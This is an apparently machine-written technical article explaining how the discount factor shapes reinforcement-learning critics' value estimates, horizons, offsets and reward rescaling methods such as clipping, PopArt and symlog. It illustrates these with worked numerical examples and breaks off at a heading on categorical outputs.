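# The discount factor in learned value estimates

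## What a critic predicts and where the discount enters

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Many agents contain a critic, a neural network that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward. The prediction depends on a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. The designer picks γ before training, and the trained critic's output does not show the value of γ. Researchers disagree about what the discount is for. Some treat it as part of the task and some as an aid to training, while others would drop it or train with several discount factors at once.

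*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a drone in a small grid world. The drone can go down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 points. With γ = 0.95, going down is worth 3.52 and going up is worth 3.26. The gap comes entirely from timing, and with γ = 1 both paths are worth exactly 4. On both paths, the first move earns no reward. On the lower path, the drone then collects one coin at each of the next four steps, and the coins count for 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. On the upper path, it receives all 4 points at the last of those steps, so each point counts for a little over 0.81.

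The values 3.52 and 3.26 alone don't show that one path spreads its reward over several steps and the other gives it all at once. A single reward of 3.71 one step away would also have a value of 3.52. Towers and colleagues prove that the expected discounted rewards at each step always add up to the value, and they point out that different lists of rewards can have the same sum. They therefore propose a critic that outputs the expected discounted reward for each step.

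### States, rewards, returns and values

A state describes the agent's situation. For the drone, it is the square the drone occupies. The description has to include everything relevant to predicting the future. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees its current camera image but not its own velocity, so the same action can lead to different outcomes even when the images are identical. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with a numerical reward and a new state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It may name one action for each state or give each action a probability.

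The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by its discount weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, and it counts in full. (Some textbooks number the rewards from 1, with the same weights.) *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward sooner. It also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

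A return is the result of a single run, so it varies from run to run if the environment or the policy involves chance. The value of a state is the expected (average) return from that state under a given policy. The critic's output is an estimate of this value and can be wrong.

A state-value critic, V(s), predicts the return if the agent follows its policy from state s. An action-value critic, Q(s,a), predicts the return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The drone's 3.52 and 3.26 are Q-values, one for each first move. If the drone chooses between them with a fair coin toss, V at the start is 3.39. If it always goes down, V is 3.52.

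Agents use the two forms differently. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind trained to play Atari games from raw pixels, has no separate policy and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common method, trains a policy directly with help from a critic. Both rely on comparisons between actions. In the drone's case, the Q-values differ only because of discounting, so at γ = 1 they are equal and the drone has no reason to prefer either path.

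### How the discount gets into the weights

A designer could train a critic by waiting until each run ends, adding up the discounted rewards and using the total as the training target. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait. It relies on the fact that everything after the first reward is itself a return, starting one step later and multiplied once by γ:

G₀ = r₀ + γG₁

The agent does not know G₁ yet, so the algorithm puts the critic's own estimate for the next state, s′, in its place. The TD target for V(s) is therefore

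r + γV(s′)

and training moves V(s) towards it.

Suppose a run passes through three states, A, B and C, in that order. Leaving A gives 1 point, leaving B gives 0, and leaving C gives 10 and ends the run. Let γ be 0.9, and let all the critic's estimates start at 0. For simplicity, suppose also that each round of training replaces every estimate with its target, calculated using the previous round's estimates.

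- In round one the target for C is 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, since nothing follows C. The target for B is 0 and the target for A is 1.
- In round two the target for B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The target for A is still 1, because B stood at 0 when the round began.
- In round three the target for A becomes 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and after that nothing changes.

The 10 points have travelled back to A through two multiplications by 0.9, although γ² appears in none of the targets. Training on the full discounted return would give the same answer, 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, with the powers of γ written out. Other discounts lead to other estimates from exactly the same experience:

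| Discount | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The order of the states also changes. A has the lowest value at γ = 0.5 and the highest at γ = 1.

When the critic is a neural network rather than a table, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. Every target contains γ, so every adjustment depends on it, except at the end of a run, where γ multiplies zero. The finished network does not store γ as a separate quantity or need it as an input, so deleting γ from the training configuration after training would not change the critic's outputs.

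Action-value critics learn the same way. In Q-learning, the method behind DQN, the target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where max Q(s′,a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in the next state.

### The training discount and the evaluation discount

The training discount, which is the γ in the critic's targets, can differ from the evaluation discount, which is the γ in the objective used to judge the agent. A game score, for example, adds up points regardless of when they were earned, so its evaluation discount is 1.

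Some papers have notation for the discount used to evaluate a policy. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as γₑ. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) labels the policy with the discount the agent used to learn it, and the value with the discount used to score the policy.

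If the chest in the drone example held 5 points instead of 4, the discount would determine which way the drone goes. At a training discount of 0.95, the chest is worth 4.07 and the coins 3.52, so the drone goes up. At 0.8, the chest is worth only 2.05 and the coins 2.36, so the drone goes down. The switch happens at about 0.87. On an undiscounted score, the drone trained at 0.8 gets 4 points where it could have had 5, even though its critic's values of 2.36 and 2.05 are correct for γ = 0.8.

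The discount used in training often doesn't match the objective. According to *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021), the objective in most applications of reinforcement learning is the undiscounted total reward. Yet for many simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the most common training discount is 0.99, while the evaluation runs for 1,000 steps. A reward 500 steps away then adds less than a hundredth of its value to the training return, although it counts in full towards the evaluation score.

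Designers accept this for practical reasons as much as principled ones. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the convention as setting γ below 1 for tasks without an end, or for stability, and usually γ = 1 otherwise. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, holds that the discount should ideally come from the task, but observes that deep reinforcement learning tends to be much more stable with a lower γ, even when the objective is undiscounted.

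### Four ingredients in one number

A value depends on the rewards, on the dynamics of the environment (how likely each next state is after each action), on the policy and on the discount. For an environment with a finite number of states, Tang and colleagues write all four in one line:

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

V is now a list with one value per state. The list r holds the expected immediate reward in each state, the table P holds the probability of moving from each state to every other, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged when it multiplies it. The policy has no symbol of its own here because it is already inside r and P: an agent that chooses differently collects different rewards and visits different states. Written out, the formula is the return again:

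V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

where Pr is the reward to expect one step ahead, P²r the reward two steps ahead, and so on. For state A in the three-state example these terms are 1, 0 and 10, which gives 1 + 10γ². Someone who knows only that the critic's output at A is 9.1 cannot work back to γ = 0.9 from it. A final reward of 8.1 with no discounting would produce the same output, as would many other combinations.

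A general value function predicts the accumulated amount of any chosen signal, not only reward. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) defines each such prediction by a signal, a discount and a policy. These three specify what to predict, and the environment's dynamics then determine the correct answer.

The discount is the only one of the four ingredients that the designer ordinarily picks as a single number. The designer may also write the reward, but the reward is a function of states and actions. The environment or its simulator determines the dynamics. The policy usually comes from training and changes as training continues.

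When an agent uses its critic to choose actions, changing γ can also change the policy, as it did for the drone with the 5-point chest, and the new policy leads to different states and rewards. Two critics trained with different discounts may therefore differ both because they weight the future differently and because they are trained on agents that behave differently.

### A discount as a constant chance of ending

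In the formula above, γ appears only in front of P, so it can also be read as the probability that the world continues after each step. Each row of P adds up to 1 because the agent always ends up in some state. Each row of γP adds up to γ, and the missing 1 − γ can be treated as the probability that the world ends and no more reward arrives. The discounted value in a world that continues therefore equals the undiscounted value in a world that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step.

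If the world survives each step with probability γ, it survives t steps with probability γᵗ. A reward r that would arrive t steps from now is then worth γᵗr on average without any discounting, which is the same amount it contributes to a discounted return. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states this equality for every policy, state and action.

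For the drone, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a 5% chance of the world ending after each step. The drone reaches the chest in about 81% of runs and gets nothing in the rest, for an average of 3.26 points. On the lower path, it collects all four coins in the same share of runs, but some of the runs that end early still yield one, two or three coins, so the average is 3.52. The difference (0.27 points before rounding) comes entirely from the runs that end early.

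The equality holds only on average. In the world that ends at random, a trip to the chest earns either 4 points or none, while in the safe world its discounted return is always 3.26. The equality also requires the chance of ending to be the same at every step, whatever the agent does. Fedus and colleagues describe a fixed γ as consistent with a belief that the agent faces a known, constant risk, and they consider this a strong assumption for richer environments. The drone's designer doesn't need to hold this belief, since the numbers are the same either way.

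The discount multiplies the environment's real chance of continuing. If an environment has a 2% chance of ending after each step and the designer trains with γ = 0.95, a reward t steps away has weight (0.98 × 0.95)ᵗ, or about 0.93ᵗ. An environment with a 5% chance of ending and a training discount of 0.98 gives the same weights and values, so the critic's outputs alone don't distinguish the two cases. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses this interpretation in its definitions and calls γ a continuation factor. A constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 0 stops the sum at the next step, as happened on leaving state C. The factor may also vary from state to state, in which case the prediction can treat some states as endings even though the environment continues.

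## How the discount sets the horizon and size of a critic's output

A world that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is 20 steps for the drone's γ of 0.95. This number is the effective horizon. It also follows from the discount weights. Call their sum W:

W = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Let W be the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. Multiplying W by γ gives the same sum without the leading 1, so W − γW = 1 and W = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100, so one point at every step forever is worth as much as one undiscounted point at each of just 100 steps.

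When γ is close to 1, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, H = 1/(1−γ). The weights from step H onward add up to γᴴ × W, so their share of the total is γᴴ. That share is 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.37 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/e, or 0.368, as γ approaches 1. Fedus and colleagues describe the horizon as a point "far beyond which rewards are neglected", since rewards just beyond it still count.

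Some authors define the horizon by the share of weight they are willing to leave out. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), it is the number of steps that covers all but a chosen share ε, which works out as ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, leaving out 5% takes 299 steps and leaving out 1% takes 459. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the half-life instead, the delay at which a reward counts for half. Setting γʰ = 0.5 and solving for h gives

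h = ln 0.5 / ln γ

For γ close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the same agent can have a "horizon" of 69, 100 or 459 steps, depending on the definition.

| Discount | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Value of 1 point at every step | Value of a single point in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 100 | 0.37 |
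| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 333 | 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the constant reward worth ten times as much but the single distant reward only about two and a half times as much, so no single multiplier converts one column of values into another.

A higher discount factor also makes the values of neighbouring states more similar. When a reward is certain and no other rewards come before it, the value grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step towards it, which is about 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained Atari agents at γ = 0.999 to extend the horizon tenfold, and they identified this similarity as a cause of instability. When an update to one state's value also changes the network's output for the next state, it moves the next target. They added a penalty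 on changes to the next state's output to keep training stable.

The sum of the weights also limits how large a correct value can be. If no reward exceeds Rmax in magnitude, no return can exceed Rmax/(1−γ) in magnitude. For rewards between −1 and 1, the range is −100 to 100 at γ = 0.99, so an output of 150 must be an estimation error. Only an agent that gets the maximum reward at every step reaches the upper limit. The drone's coins are worth 1 point each, so the limit is 20 at γ = 0.95, but the path with all four coins is worth only 3.52.

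### Steps and seconds

The discount applies once per decision, so the horizon in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. The Atari 2600 shows 60 frames a second, and agents usually choose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. At γ = 0.99, this gives a horizon of 6.7 seconds. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) also tested agents that chose an action every 30th frame, or twice a second. With the same discount, their horizon is 50 seconds.

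Two different discounts can also cover the same stretch of time if the agents act at different rates. OpenAI (2018) gave half-lives in seconds when it introduced OpenAI Five, its system for playing the team game Dota 2. The system acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second, or 7.5 times a second. At its starting discount of 0.998, the half-life was 346 decisions, or 46 seconds. OpenAI also listed a half-life of 46 seconds for the Atari agent that Pohlen and colleagues trained at 0.999. That agent's half-life was 693 decisions, but it made 15 decisions a second.

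During training, OpenAI raised the discount to 0.9997, which has a half-life of five minutes and an effective horizon of 7.4 minutes, so a figure in minutes is ambiguous unless the measure is stated. The full paper on the system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses the effective horizon instead of the half-life and defines it as T/(1−γ), with T = 0.133 seconds per decision. In one experiment, OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ of about 0.9993) and continued its training with longer horizons. The win rate against the original agent kept rising, with diminishing gains, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the discount as 1 − 1/6300, or 0.99984, which corresponds to 14 minutes. Horizons from 3 to 14 minutes all correspond to discounts between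 0.9992 and 0.9999.

A designer who changes the action rate can adjust γ to keep the horizon fixed in seconds. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, do this by raising a base discount to the power δt, the time between decisions, and multiplying each reward by δt. If an agent goes from 15 to 30 decisions a second, its discount should rise from 0.99 to the square root of 0.99, about 0.995, and its reward per decision should halve. If γ stays at 0.99, the horizon shrinks from 6.7 to 3.3 seconds. If γ changes but the reward stays at 1 per decision, the value doubles from 100 to about 200.

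A simpler rule, γ = 1 − δt/T, fixes the effective horizon at T seconds. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025), a study of legged locomotion, uses it with T = 2 seconds. This gives a discount of 0.975 at 20 decisions a second, 0.95 at 10, 0.9 at 5 and 0.83 at 3. A reward one second away has nearly the same weight at all four rates, keeping between 58% and 60% of its value.

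*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) applies the same rule to a simulated engine and reports better training than with a fixed γ. It also notes a drawback of acting more often. The same stretch of time contains more decisions, so the learner must divide credit for the same reward among more of them.

Even with a corrected discount, the Q-values of all the actions in a state move towards V as time steps get shorter, because an action that lasts a fraction of a second has little effect on the total return. Tallec and colleagues prove that the difference between Q and V disappears in the limit of continuous time. In their experiments, DQN and a related method for continuous actions broke down at short time steps despite the corrected discount. A critic's nearly equal Q-values may therefore reflect a fast action rate, and they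 don't show that the agent's choices have no effect over several seconds.

### The constant part of the output

In a continuing task, meaning one that never ends, much of a critic's output can be the same in every state. Suppose the policy has the same long-run average reward, r̄, wherever it starts. Write E[rₜ] for the expected reward t steps ahead, and split it into r̄ and a deviation from r̄. The r̄ parts add up to r̄ times the sum of the weights, so

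V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + Σ γᵗ(E[rₜ] − r̄)

The first term is an offset that does not depend on the state. The second term measures how much better or worse than average the rewards are after starting from s. As γ approaches 1, it approaches the differential value D(s), which adds up the same deviations without discounting. Calling the remaining difference e(s) gives

V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + D(s) + e(s)

where e(s) goes to zero as γ approaches 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces this form to a 1962 theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell.

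Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, illustrate the split with a loop of three states. The agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. The move from A to B pays 3 points and the other two pay nothing, so the average reward is 1. Starting from A, the agent gets 3 points immediately and then again every three steps:

V(A) = 3 + 3γ³ + 3γ⁶ + … = 3/(1−γ³)

C is one step before A and B is two steps before A, so V(C) = γV(A) and V(B) = γ²V(A). At γ = 0.8, V(A) is 3/0.488, or about 6.15.

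| Discount | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Offset | A, B and C after subtracting the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 5 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 10 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 1.01, −1.00, 0.00 |

The differential values are 1, −1 and 0. As γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the offset grows from 5 to 100, while the gap between the values of the best and worst states shrinks from 2.21 to 2.01. At γ = 0.99, even the worst state in the loop has an output of 99.

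D needs a careful definition in the loop because the running total of deviations never settles. Starting from A, the deviations are 2, −1 and −1, repeated forever, so the total cycles through 2, 1 and 0. The differential value is the average of that total, which is 1. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids the problem by defining the differential value only for processes without such a fixed cycle. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) removes the growing constant in the definition of the value function, so the function stays well defined when γ reaches 1.

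Adding a constant c to every reward raises r̄ by c, leaves the deviations unchanged, and raises every value by c/(1−γ). If each move in the loop gave 10 more points, the values at γ = 0.99 would be about 1,101, 1,099 and 1,100. The agent's task would be the same, since every policy would receive 10 more points per step.

The split does not work in an episodic task, where each run ends. With T steps left, adding c to every reward adds c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) to the value. At γ = 0.99 that is 9.6c with 10 steps left and 99c with 500 left, so the offset depends on how much of the episode remains. Adding c can also change which policy is best. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so reaching the goal sooner no longer increases the return.

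### What a large offset does to training

The offset is also the slowest part of a value to learn. If every estimate is too low by the same amount e, the TD target r + γV(s′) is too low by γe, so a full round of updates removes only a fraction 1 − γ of the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that γ below 1 makes this kind of update a contraction, so each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. An error shared by every state shrinks by exactly that factor. If a critic starts at zero and must learn an offset of 100 at γ = 0.99, it is still 37 short after 100 rounds and needs 459 rounds to come within 1. With the same average reward at γ = 0.999, the offset is 1,000 and coming within 1 takes about 6,900 rounds.

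Naik and colleagues measured the size of learned values in a queuing task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. They took the highest Q-value in each of the last 10% of states the agent visited during training. The size was 4.78 at γ = 0.5, 26.57 at 0.9, 267.91 at 0.99 and 1,434.47 at 0.999. Multiplied by 1 − γ, these become 2.39, 2.66, 2.68 and 1.43. The first three fit an average reward of roughly 2.5 points per step, but the last is only a little over half that. Either the estimates were still growing when training stopped or the agent had learned a worse policy, and Naik and colleagues report worse performance at large discounts. When they subtracted an estimate of the average reward from every reward during training, the size stayed below 0.52 at all the discounts.

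The same problem occurs in larger tasks. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and trained four common algorithms on them. At γ = 0.99, this adds 10,000 to every value. Performance fell sharply in almost every combination of task and algorithm. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the algorithms lost 55% to 96% of their advantage over random actions when the environment reset each time the robot flipped over, and 38% to 65% when the agent chose when to reset. Both ranges exclude the added 100 per step.

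The shift does not change which policies are better, so the lower scores must come from the learning process. Wan and colleagues attribute them to the network having to approximate the same large offset separately for each state, where small relative errors can hide the differences the agent needs to choose actions. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 also lowered most of the scores, by 42% to 75% on one version of the Humanoid task. This is weaker evidence about the offset, because a higher γ also gives more weight to distant rewards and makes prediction harder in other ways.

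### Comparing critics with different discounts

Two critics' outputs can't be compared without knowing their discounts. Suppose two agents play the same continuing game and their critics output 90 and 400 on average. If the first uses γ = 0.99 and the second γ = 0.999, these outputs correspond to average rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 points per step, so the agent with the smaller output is doing more than twice as well.

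Individual values cannot be converted exactly from one discount to another using the two discounts alone, because the conversion also depends on when the rewards arrive. Tang and colleagues derive a series that converts values at one discount into values at a higher one for the same policy. Each term uses the transition probabilities, P, to account for this timing. For rewards of at most 1, using values for γ = 0.99 in place of values for γ = 0.999 can cause an error of up to 900. Each further term of the series lowers that limit by 10%, so it is still 810 after the first correction.

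Multiplying the output by 1 − γ is a simpler adjustment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* builds this factor into the definition of the return so that rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gets the same result by dividing by the sum of the weights. In a continuing task, the offset becomes r̄ whatever the discount, and adding c to every reward adds only c to the output. But the factor also shrinks everything else, including quantities that were already similar:

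| Quantity | Unscaled, γ = 0.99 | Unscaled, γ = 0.999 | Scaled, γ = 0.99 | Scaled, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point at every step forever | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point at each of 10 steps, then the end | 9.56 | 9.96 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| A single point in 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |
| Gap between A and B in the loop | 2.01 | 2.00 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

Scaling by 1 − γ makes the values in the first row comparable, but it makes those in the second and fourth rows much less comparable. A short episode ends well inside both horizons, so the unscaled values nearly agree and scaling creates a tenfold difference. In the third row, scaling reverses the order because it turns the value into a weighted average over all future steps, and a single point counts for less when the average covers a longer horizon.

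The scaling does not change which action has the highest value within one critic, because it shrinks every output by the same positive factor. It also does not change the horizon, and the two agents may still follow different policies because they trained with different discounts. It gives the right scale only if the critic outputs values in the original reward units, and critics often don't when designers rescale or transform the training targets.

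## Rescaled and normalised critic outputs

Many critics don't output values in the original reward units, because designers rescale the rewards, the training targets or the errors to keep training stable. Atari games, for example, award points on very different scales, and *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) reports training losses that differed by ten orders of magnitude between games. The scale also drifts during training as the agent improves and finds new rewards. A higher discount factor also increases the constant part of a value, r̄/(1−γ), which grows tenfold when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999.

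Large targets cause trouble because they produce large weight updates. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that in ordinary gradient descent, doubling the targets doubles the updates to the network's last layer and quadruples the updates to the layers below. The lower layers' updates quadruple because the error and the last-layer weights that carry it down both double. A step size that suits rewards of 1 is therefore far too large for rewards of 1,000. DQN had to learn dozens of games with the same training settings, so its designers needed a way to put the games on a common scale.

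### Reward clipping

DQN's solution was to cut every reward off at 1 and −1:

clip(r) = max(−1, min(1, r))

This function has no inverse. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet gives 25 points and a ghost can give 1,600, and both become 1. If a game awards points in whole numbers, the critic predicts a discounted count of scoring events, with each penalty counted as −1. Without discounting, a return of 100 becomes 100 if the agent earns it one point at a time and 1 if it arrives all at once. The critic never received the original amounts, so they cannot be recovered from its weights or any saved statistics.

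Clipping can also change which policy is best. Pohlen and colleagues describe a one-throw version of Bowling in which any throw that hits at least one pin is optimal under clipped rewards. Still, counting scoring events suits many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on Time Pilot with and without clipping. The agent without clipping learned to shoot the mothership for a large reward, while the agent with clipping shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run.

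Clipping removes the scale of the rewards but leaves the scale that comes from the discount, so correct values can still reach 1/(1−γ).

### PopArt

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as a replacement for clipping. It leaves the rewards alone and normalises the training targets. The algorithm tracks a running mean μ and a running spread σ of the targets Y, and the network learns to predict

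(Y − μ)/σ

Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ gives a value in reward units. After each new target Y, the algorithm moves μ a small fraction β of the way towards Y. It updates ν, a running average of Y², in the same way, and sets σ² = ν − μ².

On its own, a change in μ and σ would alter the value of every state. Suppose the network outputs 2 for some state while μ is 50 and σ is 25, which gives a value of 100. If new targets then raise μ to 60 and σ to 40, the same output of 2 gives 140, although nothing new has happened in that state. PopArt therefore corrects the last layer's weights w and bias b at the same time:

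w_new = (σ/σ_new) w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

The output for the state becomes 1, and 40 × 1 + 60 is still 100. van Hasselt and colleagues tested the correction on a regression task with targets below 1,024, except for a target of 65,535 at every thousandth sample. After each large target, errors on the ordinary targets were high without the correction and much lower with it.

Normalisation removes most of the discount's effect on the size of the network's output. In the three-state loop that pays 3 points per lap, state A has a value of 6.15 at γ = 0.8 and 101.0 at γ = 0.99. If PopArt's statistics match the values of the three states, the network's outputs for A are 1.27 and 1.23. The difference in size is instead in μ, which is 5 at γ = 0.8 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

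Recovering the unnormalised values therefore requires μ and σ as well as the network's weights, all from the same moment in training. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the learner trains the network, then updates the statistics, then corrects the last layer, so weights saved before the correction would not match statistics saved after it. That implementation also keeps σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to avoid numerical problems.

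On 57 Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared a clipped variant of DQN with an unclipped one that used PopArt. They measured the typical size of the weight gradients in each game. Across 95% of the games, this size varied by less than two orders of magnitude with PopArt, almost four with clipping and more than six with neither. PopArt scored at least as well as clipping on 32 games, and the median difference in score was 0.4%. But performance on individual games changed a lot. With PopArt, for example, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man but did worse in Video Pinball.

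Later results were mixed. When Pohlen and colleagues replaced their own transform with PopArt in their Atari agent, overall performance was significantly worse. They suggest this was because their training data, which included human demonstrations, contained large rewards from the start, before the running statistics could adjust. Schaul and colleagues saw repeated collapses in Asterix, where the score counter resets at one million and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. This made PopArt's statistics jump, and learning became unstable.

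### Reward scaling in PPO

Many implementations of PPO divide each reward by a running measure of spread. The code keeps a discounted sum of past rewards,

Fₜ = γFₜ₋₁ + rₜ

and tracks the variance of F over training. It then replaces each reward r with

r/√Var(F)

The discount now enters twice, first through the scale of the rewards and again through the TD target. Suppose the rewards are independent of each other, with mean m and standard deviation s. The standard deviation of F is then s/√(1−γ²), and the constant part of the critic's output changes from m/(1−γ) to

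(m/s) × √((1+γ)/(1−γ))

When m and s are both 1, the result is 14.1 at γ = 0.99 and 44.7 at γ = 0.999. Without the scaling, the values would be 100 and 1,000. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the output by about 3.2 instead of 10.

The scaling code often takes γ as a separate setting. If a designer raises the critic's discount to 0.999 but leaves the scaling code's at 0.99, the output in this example is 141. Scaling still doesn't change the policy-relevant comparisons, because it shrinks every reward by the same factor, but the size of the output depends on both discounts.

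Multiplying the output by the saved spread restores the reward units if the spread was steady late in training. The code usually lacks PopArt's correction of the last layer, so the critic has to relearn its outputs whenever the spread changes. Many versions also clip the scaled rewards, often at 10 and −10, which cannot be undone. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that when rewards are rare, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly amplifies them.

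### Square-root and logarithmic transforms

Pohlen and colleagues compress the values with a fixed function:

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

The square root shrinks large values, and the small term εx keeps the inverse from becoming too steep. The inverse is

h⁻¹(x) = sign(x)(((√(1 + 4ε(|x| + 1 + ε)) − 1)/(2ε))² − 1)

Pohlen and colleagues set ε to 0.01. R2D2 and MuZero, two later DeepMind agents, used the same transform with ε = 0.001. A return of 100 becomes 10.05 with ε = 0.01 and 9.15 with ε = 0.001. Recovering the return requires the same ε that was used to transform it. For example, decoding 9.15 with ε = 0.01 gives about 85 instead of 100.

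The TD target for an action-value critic becomes

h(r + γh⁻¹(max Q(s′,a′)))

The algorithm converts the next state's estimate back into reward units, multiplies it by γ, adds the reward and compresses the result again, so the discount still applies in reward units. On six Atari games, training remained stable without the transform, but the scores were significantly worse.

Hafner and colleagues compress with a logarithm, which they call symlog:

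symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

Its inverse is symexp(x) = sign(x)(exp(|x|) − 1), which has no constant to look up. Under symlog, a return of 100 reads as 4.62 and a return of 1,000 as 6.91. (Logarithms also appear in a method for training at low discounts, where they serve to keep very small values distinguishable.)

Both functions preserve order, but they shrink differences between large values much more than differences between small ones. Symlog reduces the gap between returns of 10 and 20 to 0.65, and the gap between 1,000 and 1,010 to 0.01. In the three-state loop at γ = 0.99, the best and worst states differ by 2.01 points, or 0.020 after symlog. If every move earned 10 more points, the states would still differ by 2.01 points, but by only 0.0018 after symlog.

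The transforms also distort how values change over time. At γ = 0.99, a guaranteed reward of 100 points has a value of 100 if it arrives now and 99 if it arrives one step from now, and the ratio of the two values gives the discount. With ε = 0.001, h maps these values to 9.15 and 9.10, while symlog maps them to 4.615 and 4.605. Reading the ratios of these outputs as discounts would suggest effective horizons of about 180 steps for h and 464 for symlog, instead of the correct 100.

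### Averages of random outcomes

When outcomes are random, a nonlinear transform changes which quantity the critic learns. Suppose a run ends with 0 or 100 points with equal probability, so the value is 50. A critic that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets. Under h with ε = 0.001, the targets are 0 and 9.15, so the critic learns 4.57, which the inverse converts to 29.7 points. With symlog, the critic learns 2.31, which converts to 9.05 points.

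This can lead the agent to choose a worse action. Under h, a certain 40 points becomes 5.44, which is higher than the gamble's 4.57. An agent that picks the highest output would take the 40 points and lose 10 points on average. Knowing the exact formula doesn't help, because the critic has learned the average of the compressed outcomes, and inverting that average doesn't give the value.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that the transformed updates converge to h applied to the correct values when the environment is deterministic, or when h only multiplies by a constant. For random environments, they prove that the updates converge to a single answer if γ is below a limit that depends on how steep h and its inverse can be, and they leave higher discounts to future work. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 1/(0.51 × 100), or about 0.02, while their agent trained at γ = 0.999. Its good Atari scores are therefore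 evidence that the method works at high discounts, but the proof for random environments does not cover them.

### Categorical outputs

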